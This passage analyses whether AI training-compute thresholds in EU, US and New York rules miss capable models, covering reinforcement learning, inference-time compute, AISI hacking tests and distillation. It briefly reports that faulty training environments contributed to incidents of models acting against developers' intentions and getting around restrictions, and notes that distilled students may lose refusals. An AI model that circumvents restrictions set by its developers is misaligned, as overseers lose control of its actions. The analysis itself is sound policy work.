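V3 already outscored the largest Llama model with less than a tenth of the compute, so reinforcement learning explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. In January 2025, R1 scored 10.7 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B despite its smaller training run. V3 already led by about 4 points before DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model.

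Grok-3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, scores 139.1, slightly less than R1. R1 came out four weeks earlier and used less than 4% as much compute. The listed score may not reflect the reasoning mode that xAI also offered with Grok-3.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show how much of their progress came from outside pretraining. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, going back to GPT-3.5.

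*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a language model's loss. The model processes text it hasn't seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.9, the loss on that token is 0.11, and if p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Researchers also call the average loss "log-perplexity".

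OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 for newer models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By Raschka's definition, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent, and then to more than 45 percent.

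Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that Kaplan, in his reply to Pachocki, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Those scores are within two points of Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
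| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores differ by 22 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, predicted text better than both but scored well below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical text-prediction losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

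Two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. But if OpenAI built o1 and o3 from GPT-4o or something close to it, as the losses suggest, all three used about the same amount of pretraining compute, and a count of pretraining compute alone would not have distinguished them.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds in the same data little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz writes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

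METR measured a speed-up in pretraining in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reinforcement learning therefore explains what happened in 2024 and 2025 better than it explains everything that happened in 2026.

Pachocki goes further and regards most other methods as ways of using the intelligence that pretraining creates. His best evidence, reported by overfeed.news, is that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI had already been using reinforcement learning heavily for two years, so reinforcement learning alone was evidently not enough to produce those results.

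Some of the acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz notes that the company admits to having little held-out data and that it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka wishes OpenAI had plotted loss against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from larger training runs, which a compute threshold would detect, and how much from better methods, which it wouldn't.

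### Whether a full count restores the link

Reinforcement learning took little compute in 2024 partly because developers had only just started to use it at scale. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a stage that takes 10 percent as much compute as pretraining catches up within months. Its growth then has to slow, because it can't outgrow the supply of chips for long.

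Reinforcement learning could follow a second scaling law. OpenAI said of o3 that large-scale reinforcement learning followed the same trend as pretraining, with more compute giving better performance, and that it had increased training compute by another factor of ten. Kaplan's scores suggest that returns fell quickly. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, while the step from o1 to o3 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning and added 6.5. If each further gain requires ten times as much compute, companies will soon need very large amounts to stay ahead, and this growth will show up in any compute count that includes reinforcement learning.

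But the early gains, which took little compute, still affect the comparison. If o1's reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and o3's took ten times as much as o1's, o3's total was still less than double GPT-4o's. At the Llama family's rates, doubling compute would add 1 to 3 points, but o3 gained 22. Counting all training compute ranks o3 above GPT-4o, which counting only pretraining doesn't, but it greatly understates the difference in capability.

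Lawmakers could in theory give reinforcement learning more weight in the compute total, but they could not sensibly write a specific weight into law. Using the crude Llama comparison, each of R1's reinforcement-learning operations would have to count as between 30 and 500 ordinary ones for R1's total to match its performance. The right weight would also fall as developers used more reinforcement learning.

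Lowering the compute threshold is a simpler remedy, but it works only if reasoning training helps all leading models by similar amounts. Models would then be more capable at any given level of compute but stay in roughly the same order, so a lower threshold could still identify the most capable ones. If some developers gain much more from reasoning training than others, models trained with equal compute will differ more in capability, and no single compute threshold can separate them. Epoch AI argues that updating thresholds could account for better pretraining, but would probably not be enough when the whole training process keeps changing.

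Epoch AI was right in early 2025, because models with reasoning training were competing with models that had none. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out within two months of each other, and o3 ranked higher even though GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. Since then nearly every leading developer has adopted reasoning training, and the relationship between compute and capability looks more orderly.

The best evidence for this comes from Ivanov. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in index scores. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (range 35 to 75 percent) of the pace at which the best downloadable models improved. Results were similar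 for loss measured on code and on web pages.

If that holds more widely, roughly half of recent progress has come with better pretraining and half from everything else, including reinforcement learning, distillation and longer answers. Reasoning models would still follow a fairly regular pattern, which would support lowering the compute threshold rather than abandoning it. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed models, and he measured loss instead of compute. Two developers can reach the same loss with very different amounts of compute, as DeepSeek-V3's efficiency suggests.

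Counting reinforcement learning compute may not be enough for the US threshold to capture most of the 2026 Claude models. McCandlish's totals for these models reportedly include reinforcement learning, yet most are below 10^26 FLOP, even though Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A full count could matter more for the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP reaches it if reinforcement learning uses another 4 × 10^24.

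Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. This concern applies to compute thresholds as well as to OpenAI's proposal. The EU and California partly avoid the problem by counting compute from both stages. But they count every operation equally, so a company that wants to stay just under a threshold still gets more capability by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, at least until additional compute yields the same return in both stages.

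Some evidence already supports his concern. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic found signs that faulty training environments helped cause some recent incidents involving its models. Rewarding a model for getting around a restriction uses no more compute than rewarding it for stopping.

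## Whether inference-time compute can make a model below the line dangerous

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work through long problems, but the compute a finished model uses to do so counts towards neither threshold. If a company releases a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, users can run it with as much compute per problem as they can afford. If this compute makes up for a smaller training run, the thresholds could miss dangerous models wherever lawmakers set them.

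### Three ways to use more compute

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to let a model reason for longer. A model that writes more before it answers can split a problem into steps and go back over its mistakes. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimated how much this matters by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the older Claude model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard competition problems. Ord credits 28 of those points to reasoning that ran up to 30 times as long, and 6 to better answers at the same length. On two other tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63 and 92 percent of the gain. Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same pair of models and put the share at about half. Even at that estimate, a law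 that counts only training compute leaves out a large source of the improvement.

Another way to use inference-time compute is to make many attempts and keep the best one. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The user still has to find out which attempt worked, so this method, like reinforcement learning, probably helps most where software can check the result, as in hacking.

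A model can also work as an agent, with software that lets it use tools, shows it the results and keeps it going, sometimes for hours. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per task.

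### Why none of it enters the count

By the usual formula, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU line. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, not counting the extra computation for attention over long texts.

| Use of the finished model | Tokens | Inference compute (FLOP) | Training compute (FLOP) |
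|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^24 |
| One long agent run | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^24 |
| A thousand long agent runs | 100 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^24 |

Using a model doesn't change its training compute, because training has already ended. Even if inference compute were counted too, a thousand long runs would raise the total only from 6 × 10^24 to 6.02 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the line. Yet those runs might be enough for the model to break into a computer system that it couldn't break into with a short answer.

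Inference would use as much compute as training only after the model had processed 30 trillion tokens. A popular model could process that many by answering harmless questions, so the sum of training and inference compute would mostly reflect how much the model was used.

### Ord's argument

Earlier in 2025, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that inference could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He started from estimates that ten times as much inference compute often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. This gave him a rule of thumb, which amounts to

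E = C × m^0.7

where C is the model's pretraining compute, m is how many times the usual inference compute it gets, and E is the pretraining compute of an ordinary model that would perform equally well. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would be a tenth of the way to the EU line by the legal count and well past the US line in ability. By the same formula, a model just below the EU line needs only about 27 times the usual inference compute to match one at the US line.

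Ord acknowledged that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of inference compute can get past, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-class model might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. He thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and noted that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, so the comparison doesn't measure how much extra compute either one could use productively.

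The multiplier can also be much larger for a criminal than for a company. A company serving millions of customers can't afford to spend 10,000 times as much on every answer, but someone who needs help with one attack can spend their whole budget on it.

Ord's revised report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), was more cautious. In it, he said that inference would "complicate" the use of thresholds but not necessarily end it, because larger models benefit from inference too and the most capable models would probably still be those that used a lot of compute. His formula implies the same, since a 10^26 model keeps its hundredfold lead over the 10^24 model if its owner also multiplies its inference compute by 10,000.

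Both versions suggest a second, lower line. Lawmakers would keep 10^26 for models in general but also cover any model above, for example, 10^24 that was trained to use long reasoning. The lower line would cover DeepSeek-R1, at about 3.5 × 10^24 or slightly more. It would not cover Llama 3.1 70B, which took more compute to train but had no reasoning training. Ord concedes that a second line would make the rule more complicated and the boundary less clear. Since nearly every leading developer now uses reasoning training, the lower line would also apply to most new models of interest.

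Ord distinguishes inference in deployment from inference used in training because they affect regulation differently. The thresholds don't count compute used in deployment, and governments would find it harder to track because it doesn't require one giant data centre. But relying on it also slows the spread of a new ability, because if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

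A developer can instead use a model's long reasoning to produce training data for a better model, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its final network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055. When it searched through possible moves, its rating rose to 5,185, far above any human's. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, so this practice moves a model closer to the line.

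Ord worries about secrecy when companies use inference as part of training, because he reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis according to which the Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions.

### Whether larger models stay ahead

The rule of thumb assumes that large and small models gain equally from extra inference. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested whether they do in August 2026, while on a fellowship at MIRI. The analysis does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

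He combined test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models, with Epoch AI's training-compute figures. The four tests were GPQA Diamond, the AIME maths competition, a broad set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the models into training-compute bands between 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP, each covering about a threefold range, and into eight bands by the number of tokens they used. He then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of compute band and token band.

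Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla reports a ratio of about 25, and Ord's formula gives 27.

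All of these ratios overstate the extra compute needed, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers split a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between parameters and data, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model therefore takes four to five times as much compute, which many users could afford to buy.

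The cleanest comparison in the analysis is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute, though both are below the EU line. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests. Extra inference therefore widened the larger model's lead mainly on hard problems, which are probably closer to the dangerous uses regulators worry about.

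The wider comparison can't separate the effect of training compute from that of changes in training methods, because larger models also tend to be newer. Some of their advantage may come from better data or better reinforcement learning. Ruiloba Portilla also sorted models by half-year of release and found that newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, but their scores still levelled off. He had too few results to sort by training compute and release date at once, so he couldn't tell whether the amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute is falling.

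The bands also contain different models, so they don't show what would happen if someone gave a single model a larger budget. The analysis leaves out repeated attempts, and its tests are mostly exam-style questions with easily checked answers.

Regulators also have to worry about exceptions to these averages. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi points to DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 despite using little training compute, though reinforcement learning and efficient pretraining explain some of this performance.

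### What larger budgets did for hacking

AISI's tests measure abilities closer to the ones lawmakers had in mind. McFadyen and colleagues' data cover ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In an earlier study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 percent of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so almost any attacker could afford one.

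The gains depend heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard maths problems. On a medical test, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added less than half a point.

Newer models usually got more out of the large budgets, solving harder problems and solving them more consistently. One of the tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert many hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with less than 30 million tokens. A large budget wasn't enough for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, which levelled off within the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off near the top.

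*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between better models and bigger token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Eighteen months of better models therefore raised performance almost sixfold, far more than the tenfold increase in tokens did.

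Finding software flaws may be the exception, because many copies of a weaker model can search different parts of a program at the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines a surge in recorded flaws after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline. But the access came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. It found that Mythos Preview had a much clearer advantage in turning known flaws into working attacks, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend.

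So far, inference-time compute has mainly widened the lead of models that were already strong. In these tests, it never gave a model known to be below 10^25 FLOP a dangerous ability that larger models lacked. This is limited reassurance, because AISI's hacking results cover only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their training compute secret, so nobody can use those results to compare models above and below a threshold.

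The result is also less favourable to the US line than to the EU one. McCandlish said that some frontier Claude models are below the US line. If that is true and strong models gain the most from inference compute, leaving those models out becomes more serious as inference budgets grow.

Inference-time compute matters more for abilities that regulators already know are dangerous. An attacker only needs a model that can do the job, and one that fails with 2 million tokens may succeed with 50 million. Even if the largest models stay ahead, cheap inference lets smaller ones reach a given level of danger sooner.

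### Regulating inference instead

*Beyond Training* points out that neither the existing compute thresholds nor the UK's voluntary approach attaches any duty to inference. The EU partly makes up for this through its code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Ord notes that the code requires developers to take inference compute into account. But this applies only to models that the law already treats as posing systemic risk. The developer of a 2 × 10^25 model therefore has to consider what it could do with a lot of inference compute, while the developer of a 9 × 10^24 model doesn't unless the Commission designates that model individually.

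A separate threshold for inference would be hard to write. Ord objects that it would regulate particular uses of dangerous objects, whereas the present rules regulate the objects themselves. Whether a model crossed the line would depend on how each customer used it, which its developer couldn't know before release. The line would also have to be extremely low. The 100-million-token run in the earlier example took 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single A100 chip at full speed could do in less than a day. A threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover much ordinary programming work.

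Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds four objections:

- Researchers understand the relation between inference and capability less well than the relation between training and capability, and it varies with the task and the model.
- Several people can run the same model in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, so each stays under a limit that they exceed together.
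- It is unclear where one run ends, because a model can save its results and another can pick them up later.
- A model that keeps learning while it works blurs the distinction between inference and training.

The last two could matter a lot for agents that work for weeks. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without a human, and raising the limit only after shorter sequences have proved safe.

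Measuring inference is the easier part, at least for models that run on a company's own servers. According to *Beyond Training*, the major providers already record the tokens in every request for billing. But a regulator would have to watch enormous numbers of small, automated requests, which raises privacy problems that monitoring a few training runs does not. This monitoring would not cover users who download a model and run it on their own chips.

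Testing models with large budgets avoids some of these problems. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will allow and test for dangerous abilities at that level. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report results across a range of budgets. AISI has found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on hacking tasks, so finding a model's ceiling can become expensive even when single runs are cheap. Developers of downloadable models can't declare a maximum budget, because each user decides how long to let the model run.

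## Whether distillation moves capability below the line

Distillation adds to a model's abilities by drawing on compute that a developer has already used for a different model. Large developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, which run faster and need fewer chips. In China it has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents.

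### How a teacher trains a student

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer has a strong model (the teacher) answer a large set of questions, and saves the answers along with any reasoning it shows. The developer then discards the poor answers and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) to predict the remaining answers, including any saved reasoning, token by token.

A developer with full access to the teacher can pass on more. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability qᵢ to every possible next token i, and the student assigns its own probability pᵢ. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

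−Σ qᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". An ordinary document teaches the student only that "Canberra" comes next. A teacher that gives Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent also shows it which wrong answer is nearly right, so the student learns more from each token.

The student also avoids most of the searching, because it starts with solutions that the teacher has already found. A model that learns by reinforcement learning has to find good solutions itself, and many of its attempts fail. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and took 3 percent as much compute to train.

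Meta's Llama 4 models, announced in April 2025, show what this can do to a legal count. The teacher, Behemoth, used 288 billion parameters on each token, and Meta's training data came to roughly 30 trillion tokens. One of its students, Maverick, used 17 billion parameters and about 22 trillion tokens:

Behemoth: 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

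Behemoth, the teacher, is at five times the EU compute threshold, and Maverick, the student, is at less than a quarter of the threshold. Yet Meta reported that Behemoth scored 73.7 percent and Maverick 69.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Behemoth was still in training then, so the final gap might have been wider.

### What DeepSeek-R1's students could do

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six models distilled from it. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, without any reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce, most of them worked reasoning problems. DeepSeek reported the scores below. The compute figures for the distilled models come from the usual formula and cover the original Qwen and Llama models.

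| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 3.5 to 3.9 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama 70B student | about 6.5 × 10^24 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 32B student | about 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | about 9 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | about 1.8 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% |

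The 7B student was trained with less than a tenth of the compute set by the EU threshold. It far outscored GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's leading model eight months earlier, in maths and roughly matched it in science.

The fine-tuning used very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the 32B student model was trained on each one twice, it took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or one two-thousandth of what Alibaba had used to train the underlying Qwen model. For a model of this size, distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, the result scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version.

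The two largest students are exceptions to the usual pattern of distilling a large model into a small one. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters on each token, so the 32B student took about as much compute to train as its teacher, and the 70B student took nearly twice as much. Since the teacher was itself below the EU line, these students are evidence of how little compute it takes to pass on ability, but they didn't move capability from above a legal line to below it.

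### What the student loses

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne says distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model does. The results for R1's students suggest that science suffers more than maths. GPQA Diamond, a science test, has four options per question, so guessing earns 25 percent. The 7B student kept about half of R1's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5B student about a fifth. In maths, where guessing earns almost nothing, they kept 70 and 36 percent. These figures don't cleanly measure what R1 passed on, because the students' base models already had some ability and Alibaba had given the two smallest extra maths training. But it makes sense that a small model could learn a way of working through problems more easily than a large store of specialist facts.

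If the pattern extends to dangerous abilities, distillation should help a small model more with tasks that depend on careful reasoning, such as some kinds of hacking, than with biology tasks that require a lot of obscure knowledge. This is a guess based on two exams, neither of which tests dangerous abilities. A model can also look up facts it doesn't know, which would narrow the difference.

Distillation may also remove safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of this happening when American models are distilled, though he was referring to guardrails meant to keep answers neutral and truthful. Refusals could be lost too, because a student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. It could therefore be weaker than its teacher but more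 willing to help with something harmful.

There is some evidence of distillation in military research. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. This establishes interest and effort, but not how much capability the Chinese systems gained, which is what matters for a compute threshold.

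### Whose compute it is

Producing a distilled model takes compute to train the teacher, run the teacher to produce training material, and train the student. Every rule counts the student's training, but the rules differ on the other two.

The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Not all lawyers read the guidelines as leaving out the teacher. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets them as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model at all. But the guidelines' annex lets providers leave that compute out of the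 cumulative total, which is the total that matters for systemic risk.

Three months after the guidelines came out, the Commission's research centre published a study by outside experts, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, that proposes a different rule for which compute to count. They would count an operation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs tied to that particular model. Generating reusable synthetic data would therefore not count, just as the effort of writing a textbook does not. Erben and colleagues admit that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's recital, which lists synthetic data generation as something to include. They would count the compute used to run a teacher model that supplies probabilities because, they argue, other developers can't easily reuse those probabilities.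 That is debatable, since a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text are the same whichever student learns from them. The study also lists distillation as an unsolved accounting problem.

American rules mostly don't address distillation. Executive Order 14110 mentioned neither teacher models nor synthetic data. California's definition, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises it, doesn't mention teacher models either.

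New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-AI law signed in December 2025, originally covered any model distilled from one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, provided the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities", according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 deleted the clause and brought the act's definition of covered models into line with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The clause would have covered very few distilled models, because $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, whereas fine-tuning the 32B student on R1's examples would have cost around $1,000.

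| Rule | Training the teacher | Running the teacher for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU guidelines | Left out | Counted, except for public data |
| Erben and colleagues' proposal | Left out if the teacher is already finished | Counted only if tied to the student |
| SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act, original version | Student covered if the teacher was above 10^26 and distillation cost over $5 million | Part of neither total expressly |
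| RAISE Act, amended version | Clause removed | Not mentioned |

For most student models, counting the compute used to generate their training text changes little. R1 would have needed about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for each one it kept, the total would be about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's phi-4 as an extreme case, where generating synthetic data took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute. An addition of that size matters only for a model already close to a threshold.

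Passing on probabilities can take far more compute, because the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. Running Behemoth over Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the compute of Maverick's own training and enough to put Maverick over the EU line. Meta got most of those probabilities from passes Behemoth was already making during its own training. Nobody has settled whether such shared compute counts toward the teacher, the student or both.

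Only a rule that also counts the teacher's training compute would reliably cover a powerful teacher's students. Epoch AI observes that the teacher's compute largely determines what a student can learn, which is a good argument for including it. But the rule would also add the teacher's full total to every small student, even one trained only to sort emails. It would hardly have mattered for R1's students, because adding R1's total to theirs leaves all but the 70B model below 10^25 and puts that one almost exactly at the threshold.

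The student's developer may also not know the teacher's total training compute. UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train models on human-style preferences, draws on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably trace how much each teacher's compute contributes to the student's ability. They suggest that regulators look instead for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A good student would stand out on that test even if its developer had reported its compute honestly, so the test might be more useful for finding such models than for catching false reports.

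### The accusations against Chinese developers

American claims about distillation began with DeepSeek. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Just Security). In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made wider accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memo, which the Chinese embassy called pure slander (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). That month Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China competition and a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract American models' capabilities (Toner 2026).

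The most detailed official accusation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and tie it specifically to DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

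Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In November, a US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. According to AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

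The quantity of text doesn't settle whether distillation moves capability below the threshold. Even 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, so the company still had to do nearly all of the ordinary training itself. But the models distilled from R1 learned a great deal from only a few billion tokens.

R1-Zero is better evidence, because its steep improvement in maths came from reinforcement learning without a teacher's worked solutions. V3's pretraining text could have included some writing by American models, but that would hardly explain an improvement that came after pretraining. V3's low training cost is also due in large part to its mixture-of-experts design, which copied text would not provide. For DeepSeek in early 2025, distillation therefore looks more like "one factor" than "the main reason". The agencies may have stronger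 private evidence about the other five companies and about later models.

### Looking for a case

Distillation explains why a compute threshold missed a dangerous model only if the model was below the threshold and would have been safer if trained with the same compute but without distillation.

Maverick fits the first part of that description, since its teacher was above the EU line and Maverick was not, but it isn't known to have met any of the four indicators of danger. R1 comes closer to fitting the whole description. It was below both lines, the US government says that its developer distilled American models to train it, and several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025. But those restrictions were mainly about where users' data went, which would have been a concern with a much weaker model too.

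The 2026 Claude models could be a case against the US threshold if Anthropic trained any of the dangerous ones on a larger model's outputs using fewer than 10^26 operations, but McCandlish's statement doesn't show whether it did.

Distillation has moved general ability below the EU line at least once. It could also put a dangerous model below the line, though no case has been confirmed. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously because R1's student models needed so little compute. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, since developers seldom publish both a student's compute and its teacher's identity.

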